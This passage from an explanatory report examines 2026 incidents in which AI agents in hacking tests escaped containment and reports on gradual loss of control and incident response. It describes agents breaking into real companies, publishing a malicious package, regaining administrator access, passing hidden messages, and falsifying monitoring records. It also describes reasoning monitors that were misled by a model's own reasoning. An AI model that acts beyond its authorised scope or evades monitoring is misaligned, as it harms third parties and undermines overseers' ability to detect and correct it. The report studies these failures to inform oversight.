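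The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It has found no resulting harm.

That one-hour response is the fastest documented among the tests, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI acknowledges that such a system could have blocked the agents sooner, and that in several cases only human vigilance kept them from succeeding.

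During ordinary work at Meta, not in a test, an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a public reply on its own initiative. Stevie Bonifield reported for The Verge that the advice was wrong and that for almost two hours Meta employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

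### Break-ins that people found only by searching

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July it notified the three organisations that its models had broken into. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

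In one incident, an Anthropic model published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it. The removal partly stopped the harm weeks or months before Anthropic knew that its model had caused it, which shows that an automatic defence can end an incident without anyone learning its source.

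The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. If somebody had routinely read one run in twenty, as the caseworkers in the invented welfare office did with their drafts, they would have had about a 26% chance of reading at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 7,000 transcripts, many of them very long.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company had searched only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and it had wrongly left out one set. It found the mistake in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of them for its model Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

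Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had false information that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they wrote that they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, 47 days after finding the incidents. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. It has not found a definite root cause for the biased reasoning.

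The correction matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Disconnecting the tests from the internet deals with an operational failure, but a reckless model would still act recklessly if someone connected another machine by mistake.

Google's case surfaced in the same way. The testing firm Irregular ran the exercise in May and alerted Google in late July. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), the public learned of it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries. Google argued that it did not need to announce the break-ins because its model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered the mistake. Critics replied that breaking into three companies without permission is a serious failure of containment, whatever the model did next. Google did inform the three companies, but outsiders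 can hardly judge how often such incidents happen if developers announce only the ones they consider harmful.

Meta has published the least. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

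Irregular had also built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. It said the Google case involved the same issue that had affected other AI developers, and that it had notified all of them in late July, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). So a fault at one supplier led to break-ins by several companies' models from January onwards, and nobody noticed the fault for about half a year.

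### Harm that sets off no alarm

Most of these discoveries followed from one conspicuous attack. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, and its announcement and a second alert led OpenAI to identify them as its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to run its own search, and the fault at Irregular then came to light. If OpenAI's agents had been harder to detect in July, Anthropic's January break-in might still be unknown. The published cases are therefore a minimum count. The AI Incident Database's *Google DeepMind* page lists another, in which agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into websites and impersonated staff of an AI research organisation.

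Anthropic searched under favourable conditions. It had a complete record of each run, and it knew what to look for once OpenAI had published. An internet connection is either present or absent, so a computer can search 481 million transcripts for one.

A gradual loss of control gives no such signals. When a caseworker begins to skim drafts, no connection opens and no data leaves the building. The office would first have to suspect that its reviews had become careless, and then have records that could confirm it, such as review times or how many planted errors reviewers caught. Anthropic needed seven months to find a break-in into someone else's computers, even with every step on file, so a slow decline in oversight would probably take longer to notice.

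AI used to search for incidents can also be misled by the reasoning of the model it is checking. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real. Monitors that can block actions during a test reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

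### The political response

Governments and company leaders reacted more slowly than the security teams. The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts searching its own tests | 23 July | 2 |
| Senate letter asks for federal rules | 7 August | 17 |
| Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | 12 September | 53 |
| European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | By mid-October | about 86 |
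| News of planned EU investigations | 4 December | 136 |

The letter, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, and warned against waiting for "a more consequential incident". Other company leaders backed Amodei, but President Trump rejected limits on AI development because he was more worried about losing the US lead over China, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

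The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on 3 August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that was also an experiment, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. One likely obstacle to charges is intent, because Robert Morris released his worm deliberately, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the test.

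Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research applies to such tests, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which most of these incidents happened.

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November article "New York RAISE Act". Both legislatures had passed their laws before the July incidents.

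If both deadlines had applied to every case, and developers had reported to the state on the day they informed the public, OpenAI would have met both, since it published a day after it made the connection. Anthropic took six days, so it would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. Google took about seven weeks and would have missed both.

These deadlines would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because a developer cannot report an incident before it knows about it. For the January break-in, New York's 72-hour reporting period would have begun in August. A duty to search old test records regularly would do more to shorten the seven months before that.

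### Do early failures bring correction?

Some people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect visible failures to lead to rules and safeguards while the stakes are still low. In Christiano's less hopeful scenario, people fix each visible failure but leave the deeper problem alone. Kasirzadeh fears that repeated damage will weaken society until it can no longer respond well. The events of 2026 give some support to all three views.

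The hopeful view best explains the weeks after 21 July. Anthropic took two days to start its search. Irregular repaired the faults in its test environments. AISI is introducing live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and OpenAI is strengthening its network protections and writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made within a month of its disclosure. Anthropic has also set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models.

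The models may have improved as well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement, but it still considers the 30% rate concerning. Models may also behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

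Events at OpenAI before 21 July fit Christiano's view much better. The repair of 5 and 6 July lasted two days. It removed the weakness that responders had found, but it could not change the agents. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when they could reach the message board and the internet, and on 8 July these agents found a new way to pass messages. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

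OpenAI's disclosure of its failure also did not prevent one at AISI. Four days later, on 25 July, AISI's agents began acting against real people in a test that deliberately gave them access to the open internet. AISI admits that it had not reconsidered the risk of such access quickly enough as models became more capable. Four days is very little time for a public body to change its procedures, though Anthropic had stopped its own tests in two days.

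Kasirzadeh's fear that repeated shocks will weaken institutions has the least evidence. The agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool and falsified some records, and both could have hampered a response. In November the US National Security Agency lost access to its classified communications network while repairing software flaws that researchers had reportedly investigated with AI, according to the AI Incident Database. But the agency said that its most important functions kept working, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI all had stronger defences after their incidents. The damage in 2026 was too small to test the fear properly.

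The timing suggests that publicity did much to widen the response. The warnings of May, June and early July stayed inside OpenAI and led to narrow repairs or none, while the public disclosure led several organisations to check their own systems for the same problem. The breach of Hugging Face was also far more serious than the earlier signs, which may explain part of the response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. Outside investigators could also examine a developer's decisions, which OpenAI excluded from the first review.

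How much a developer stands to lose from a safeguard also seems to affect whether it acts. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI promised closer monitoring of its models' chains of thought. The next month it released GPT-6 Astra, even though the model was harder to monitor. Closing off a test network delays some research for a few weeks, whereas holding back a finished model means losing sales to competitors.

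## Why control given up gradually may be hard to regain

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their hacking tests within hours because no outsider depended on the tests. A country whose welfare offices, banks and courts ran on AI agents could not shut those agents down as quickly, even if everyone understood what had gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could hand over control to AI systems and be unable to take it back. Its scenario involves no sudden jump in AI abilities and no conspiracy by AI systems. The paper's concept is broader than the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because it includes cases where each AI system follows its instructions while people lose influence over the institutions that issue those instructions.

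### Six claims about why institutions serve people

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
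4. Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a drift in one can worsen the drift in the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

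One view is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. An employer who treats workers badly enough loses them, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey. People rarely think of this dependence as a safeguard because every society has had it.

### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

Most people have money to spend because they work, and companies make what those people want to buy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Kulveit and colleagues put workers' pay at around 60%, using a broader measure than the official series for businesses. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. If AI can do the harder tasks too, wages could disappear, and companies would have less reason to produce for people who depend on wages.

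Several pressures push companies to replace workers with AI. Human expertise takes years to acquire, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Young people may also stop training for a job they expect to disappear, which makes the job easier to automate. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything, so rising wages would not prove that workers are safe.

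Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to vanish when their communities failed. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such ideas circulating without any followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. What users and journalists wrote about Sydney became training data, and a later model from Meta would produce the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

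States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted educated workers and willing recruits had a reason to build schools and extend the vote, and officials and soldiers could refuse an order they found monstrous. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and policed its citizens with AI systems would depend on those citizens far less.

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already live mainly on oil income rather than their citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence for the milder claim that a state can look after its citizens fairly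 well and still give them little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these three systems have on one another can spread harm as well as correct it. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household budgets recover, but people come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on them.

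This reply shows that nobody can count on the links to protect people, but not that the links will do more harm than good. Voters who still have power could use the state to protect their incomes for a long time.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

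Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 90% to 20%. People then spend more than twice as much as before, although most economic activity no longer serves them. If AI companies bid up the price of land, energy and food fivefold, people's larger budget buys less than half as much of these goods as it used to. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute therefore depends heavily on the prices of scarce goods.

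For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence on the surrounding society. In politics, AI systems would draft laws, advise ministers and explain existing law to them.

Relative disempowerment is not obviously a catastrophe if people can end it when they want to. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI alone does not make it permanent.

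### Four causes of irreversibility

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. For control over AI, it is more useful to ask what people would have to rebuild and whether anyone could make them do it. Four obstacles could make control hard to regain.

| Cause | Why people cannot go back | What would help |
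|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Too few people can do the work | Training, while experts remain to teach |
| Infrastructure that needs AI | The work has become too fast or complex for any staff | Simplifying or rebuilding the system |
| Competitors | Whoever withdraws loses customers, income or security | An agreement that rivals keep |
| Lost political power | Those who want to go back cannot make it happen | Influence that does not depend on being needed |

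The hypothetical welfare office had lost its skills. An emergency shutdown would stop its AI agents in a day but would not bring back its caseworkers.

Changes to infrastructure can prevent people from taking back control even if every caseworker stays. Suppose the government replaces the old rulebook with one that accounts for each claimant's circumstances in detail, because AI agents can apply rules of any length. Payments become fairer, but a person now needs five times as long to decide a claim. Without the agents, the office would need about 290 fully trained caseworkers to decide its 2,000 weekly claims, up from 60. People could also become unable to take over financial markets that trade too fast for them, or to apply laws that officials write for machines to interpret.

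*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how competitors could punish a company for taking back control from its AI systems. In its example, a board overrules the systems' strategy, and the share price collapses because the strategy was better. Laws that limit AI face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to give up some economic value, and the more value a limit gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt these limits, the countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

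This competition could begin well before AI agents replace whole teams. According to *Who's in Charge?*, people will probably first compete with teams that combine humans and AI assistants. If the teams that defer most to their assistants also work fastest, they will win business from teams that think for themselves, even when their work reflects human values less well.

Lost political power is the most serious of the four causes because it prevents people from dealing with the others. A parliament that answers to its voters can pay for ten years of training, order a simpler rulebook and negotiate with rival countries. Without political power, people could know exactly what needs rebuilding and be unable to rebuild it. Strikes work only if someone needs the workers, and a government that can predict and prevent every protest has little reason to give way.

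### How fast skills could disappear

Suppose that unused skill decays at a continuous rate r. After t years, the share that remains is:

skill left = e^(−rt)

If people cannot run a service with less than a share m of their original skill, the way back closes after:

t = ln(1/m) / r

If skill decays at 20% a year and a service needs at least half of the original skill, this gives 0.69/0.20, or about 3.5 years. A service that needs 80%, as a surgical ward might, would have only 1.1 years.

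People begin to lose their skill when they stop doing the work, which can be years before the agents fail. In the welfare office, the caseworkers had largely stopped judging claims four years before the agents began to misread irregular earnings. If their skill declined at 20% a year, they would have had 45% of it left on the day of the first wrong payment, and the office would already have been unable to hand the work back to them.

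The decline is faster when staff leave. The office went from 60 caseworkers to eight in four years, a continuous rate of about 50% a year. If its capacity is the number of caseworkers times their average skill, this rate adds to the 20% yearly decline in skill to make 70%, and the office loses half its capacity in one year.

Practice slows the decline. If it restores a share p of the missing skill each year, the skill level no longer falls to zero but settles at:

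long-run skill = p / (p + r)

If people lose 20% of their remaining skill each year, practice has to restore more than 20% of the missing skill each year to keep them above half of full skill. If practice restored 30%, they would settle at 60% of full skill. An office can therefore stay able to take work back from agents for as long as it likes, but it has to pay people to do work that an agent could do more cheaply.

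The 20% is an assumption, and there are few real measurements. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew well by hand, even when they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If that pattern holds elsewhere, caseworkers would lose the judgement needed to decide a case long before they forgot how to fill in the paperwork.

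For AI, most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. That is a relative fall of about a fifth, though differences in patients or season may explain part of it.

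A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors carried out 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the improvement did not last once they stopped using it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, though it studied only six.

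The Norwegian study is somewhat stronger evidence than the Polish one because it covered more examinations and tested the same doctors after the software was gone. Together, the two studies do not settle whether AI assistance erodes this skill at all. The doctors in both also kept examining every patient themselves, whereas the caseworkers stopped doing the work for years, so the results cannot confirm or rule out a 20% annual loss.

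### What it is worth to keep the way back open

Economists worked out the value of being able to reverse a decision while studying a different problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. An owner who waits can still either build or leave the land wild, and may by then know more about what it is worth.

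Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to hand its work to AI agents. Adoption brings a gain of 10 now. Later it brings either a further gain of 40, with probability 0.7, or a loss of 100, with probability 0.3.

- If adoption is irreversible, it is worth 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = 8.
- If the organisation waits until it knows the outcome, it gives up the 10 but adopts only in the good case. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28.
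- If it adopts now and can withdraw freely in the bad case, it gets both advantages, worth 10 + 28 = 38.

Irreversible adoption looks acceptable on its own, since 8 is more than nothing. It is nevertheless the worst of the three choices. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of being able to decide later as:

option value = E[max(adopt, don't adopt)] − max(E[adopt], E[don't adopt])

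E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the value of deciding after the outcome is known, which here is 28. The second is the value of deciding based on the average. Adopting averages −2 and not adopting averages 0, so the second term is 0. The difference between the two terms can never be negative, and it does not depend on anyone being averse to risk. Fisher admits that cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have used averages for generations.

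The option to wait matters more as the possible loss grows. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, irreversible adoption would be worth −262, while waiting would still be worth 28, because people who wait can avoid the bad outcome whatever its size.

### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime, as the OECD stresses in its account of this method. If the organisation will know no more next year, waiting is worth nothing, and irreversible adoption, worth 8, is the better choice. Irreversible adoption is also better if rivals take so many customers that a late adopter gains only 10 in the good case instead of 40, which reduces the value of waiting to 7.

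| Choice | Waiting reveals the outcome | Waiting teaches nothing | Rivals leave a late adopter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 28 | 0 | 7 |
| Adopt with a free way back | 38 | 10 | 38 |

Adopting with a way back comes first in every column. Even an organisation that learns nothing can take the first 10 and then withdraw.

Waiting is often worthwhile even if what we learn is imperfect. If a test predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 16. Waiting is better than irreversible adoption as long as the test is right at least about two-thirds of the time.

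*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, adds a limited trial to the options of committing and waiting. A company that waits can watch the technology improve, but it can learn how AI would work in its own offices only by trying it. In the example above, a trial that reveals the outcome is worth 28 minus its cost, so it is better than irreversible adoption if it costs less than 20.

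Even with rivals, waiting is best for everyone together. If all the organisations could agree to wait, each would expect 28 instead of 8. A company that fears only being overtaken would have good reason to keep such an agreement, but one that hopes to overtake the rest might break it. Even without rivals, a company that bears only a tenth of the damage will prefer irreversible adoption to waiting, because it values irreversible adoption at 35.

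### Collingridge's dilemma

Withdrawing is rarely free. If it costs c, adoption is worth 38 − 0.3c, as long as c is below 100. If c is above 33, the organisation does better to wait, and at 100 adoption is worth no more than if it were irreversible.

Control tends to become harder to regain while people are still learning what harm a technology can do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

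Suppose the cost of withdrawing from AI starts at zero and rises by 20 units a year, as skills fade and other systems are built around the agents. If the outcome becomes clear within about twenty months, early adoption was the right choice. If it takes five years, the organisation has made an irreversible decision without meaning to. A director could sincerely promise at every stage that the organisation can always go back, but this would be true only in the first year.

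Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct rather than trying to predict their effects. For AI agents, that would mean slowing the rise in c, for instance by making sure that some caseworkers keep up their skills and that the rulebook stays short enough for people to use.

### Would people push back?

Critics often complain that the gradual scenarios lack clear steps from widespread use of AI to lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more specifically that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies provoked movements, counter-movements and political conflict.

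Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before such AI exists, and the loss of control could then take different courses, reverse or speed up suddenly. This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but not the future safer overall, since conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

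Opposition is most likely to work early, while the economy and the state still need people. Strikes, taxes and votes lose power as that need shrinks. So Jedlička's objection is strong if people become alarmed in the first years, but much weaker if prosperity keeps them content until late.

Researchers have made some progress on the missing steps. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model how people could lose the ability to decide. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he names three mechanisms. Organisations may automate a decision so that people no longer take part in it, they may add AI systems to the group that makes it, or an AI system may choose which options people see. In the last case, the director of the welfare office might receive three budget plans every year and pick one freely,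 without ever learning that hiring caseworkers had been possible.

Boudreaux would track nearly the same signs of weakening oversight as Mitchell and colleagues, and also how many kinds of decisions each system handles. Someone could look for these steps and fail to find them, which makes the scenario easier to test but is not evidence that the steps will occur.

### Would owners and officials stay in charge?

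Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies, land and computers. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. A small number of owners and officials would keep their influence even if most people lost theirs. Davidson sees no reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them.

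If he is right, somebody still controls the AI systems, so the outcome is not loss of control as the Safety Report defines it. But everyone else might find that outcome just as hard to reverse.

A reply below Davidson's essay, evidently by Kulveit, questions whether those who keep formal power also keep real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but monarchs no longer decide how to spend it. Similarly, the head of a large institution often serves it more than commands it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. So although the British example is good evidence that a title can outlast the power behind it, it does little to show that power can be lost without a fight.

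Ownership has a similar weakness because it depends on a state that enforces property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but people who live on investments have nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing those rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer. Many of those landowners went on living very comfortably, so the case is also some evidence that people can lose power without becoming poor.

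### Could delegation leave people better off?

Davidson also argues that not every handover is a loss. People are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and AI systems that shared their aims might govern far better, so refusing to delegate to such systems could be a grave mistake.

Kulveit replies by asking whose aims the systems would share. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever that institution proposes. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is close to a dictatorship. Davidson proposes giving every citizen an AI system that represents their political interests, which might avoid both outcomes if the state let those systems have any influence.

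In the option example, a free way back raised the value of adoption from 8 to 38. The difference of 30 is the probability of the bad outcome times the loss it would cause. If strong evidence reduced that probability from 30% to 1%, the way back would be worth only 1, and an expensive effort to keep it open would be a waste. So people who are very confident in AI systems can reasonably care less about reversibility. But gathering such strong evidence is slow and expensive, and a company that skips it can overtake one that doesn't.

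Davidson's last objection is that people can study a gradual problem as it develops, with AI to help them, so he would leave much of the work for later. Like Shulman, he doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. Postponing the work is reasonable for problems that people can still fix when they appear, but it is risky when people are losing skills, because those skills may be gone before the first visible failure.

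Estimates of the danger differ widely. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both are personal judgements that don't rest on conclusive data.

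### The premises that carry the weight

How hard it would be to regain control depends largely on how completely AI replaces people. If hospitals, power stations and armies still need even a tenth of their staff, those people can refuse to work, and institutions have to take them into account. The argument is strong only if AI does nearly everything, including physical work.

How hard control is to regain depends even more on whether votes and property lose their force once nobody needs the people who hold them. Rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil, suggest that they can, though Norway, an oil-rich democracy, suggests that this isn't inevitable. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and still have great influence in most democracies. But they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and no country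 has yet tried to protect the rights of a whole population that the economy didn't need.

If those rights hold, voters can decide to restore lost skills and fix complicated infrastructure, though both would be expensive. Competition between countries is harder to solve, because a country with healthy elections may still be afraid to slow down alone.

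## What stopping and recovering would cost

Switching off AI systems to regain control may cause further harm, on top of the harm the systems have already done. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan that accounts for both. It uses the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, so it covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

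In an emergency, people first detect a problem and verify that it is real. Gruetzemacher leaves these steps to others and concentrates on how people then contain the problem, remove its cause, and recover.

### From containment to recovery

Containment stops an incident from spreading by cutting off something the AI systems need. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, roughly in order of how much damage shutting each one down would do. Containment can succeed even if an AI system still exists, as long as the system can no longer act freely.

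Containment changes an AI system's surroundings but not the system itself, so the incident can resume at almost the same scale if people reconnect the networks before removing the cause. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents reached the internet again 47 hours after staff had restarted a rebuilt service. In a national emergency, a second shutdown would probably do more harm than the first, because people would already have used up much of their stored food and medicine.

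Some causes are easy to remove. If agents have fallen into a harmful pattern by coordinating, switching off the channel they use may be enough. If an AI system is working against people, they would have to replace the networks and computers it might be on, or never lift containment, to be nearly certain of having removed it. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A cheaper precaution is to restart machines in a "safe mode" with limited functions until the checks are complete.

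Recovery has to repair the damage from containment as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher would judge it by its speed and by whether people can still change course afterwards. A recovery that restored the electricity but left a small group in charge of everything would be inadequate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides recovery into restoring control, technical systems and society. A hospital's computers, for example, may work again months before its waiting lists are back to normal.

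### Automatic halts and planned escalation

A response plan is useful only if people can still regain control. Where that would otherwise be impossible, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing in advance so that it would be possible, though very costly. Manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless a human-run facility regularly renews their permission to operate. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that cannot be overridden through a network.

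During a crisis, people may not know whether they can still regain control. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment among the "extremely costly" cases, but says it includes situations where people cannot decide collectively to switch AI systems off. A response plan would not help in those situations, because people could not agree to use it.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. Adversarial loss is roughly active loss of control. Accidental loss includes passive loss through dependence and fast failures that no system intended, which arise among many agents.

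Automatic halts suit accidental cases because the harmful process usually ends when people break the connections that sustain it. Engineers already use them in nuclear reactors, which shut down when safety limits are exceeded, and in power grids, which disconnect equipment when the frequency drifts too far. Such a halt requires no permission, and operators can reset it quickly after a false alarm. Gruetzemacher adds that if the halting mechanism itself breaks, the AI systems should disconnect rather than keep running.

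An adversarial system may adapt to whatever people do, for example by hiding until they relax. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends planned escalation, in which each step is more drastic than the last, needs approval from a higher authority, and stays in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

It can take a long time to tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure, then withdrew that explanation 47 days after discovering the break-ins. Anyone choosing a response in the first hour would have had to guess which kind they were facing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to recognise the difference.

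### Three classes of response

| Class | Adversarial loss: planned escalation | Accidental loss: automatic halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems as a countermeasure | Kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, disabling robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing power |
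| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down electricity and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

A Class 0 response affects at most one facility. The hacking tests of 2026 needed nothing more, since the developers could stop them alone.

The table comes from Gruetzemacher's summary, which lists automatic halts even for Class 2. The main text advises against them at that level except in extreme circumstances. The main text is more convincing, because a false alarm from a faulty sensor would kill people if it cut off a continent's electricity, whereas stopping one office's agents for an hour would only delay a few claims.

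Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response when the incident's damage reaches about the size of the damage the response would do. Decision-makers will rarely be sure how bad an incident would become, so a fuller version of the rule includes their uncertainty. Shutting down is worthwhile if:

probability of the harm × harm prevented > cost of the shutdown

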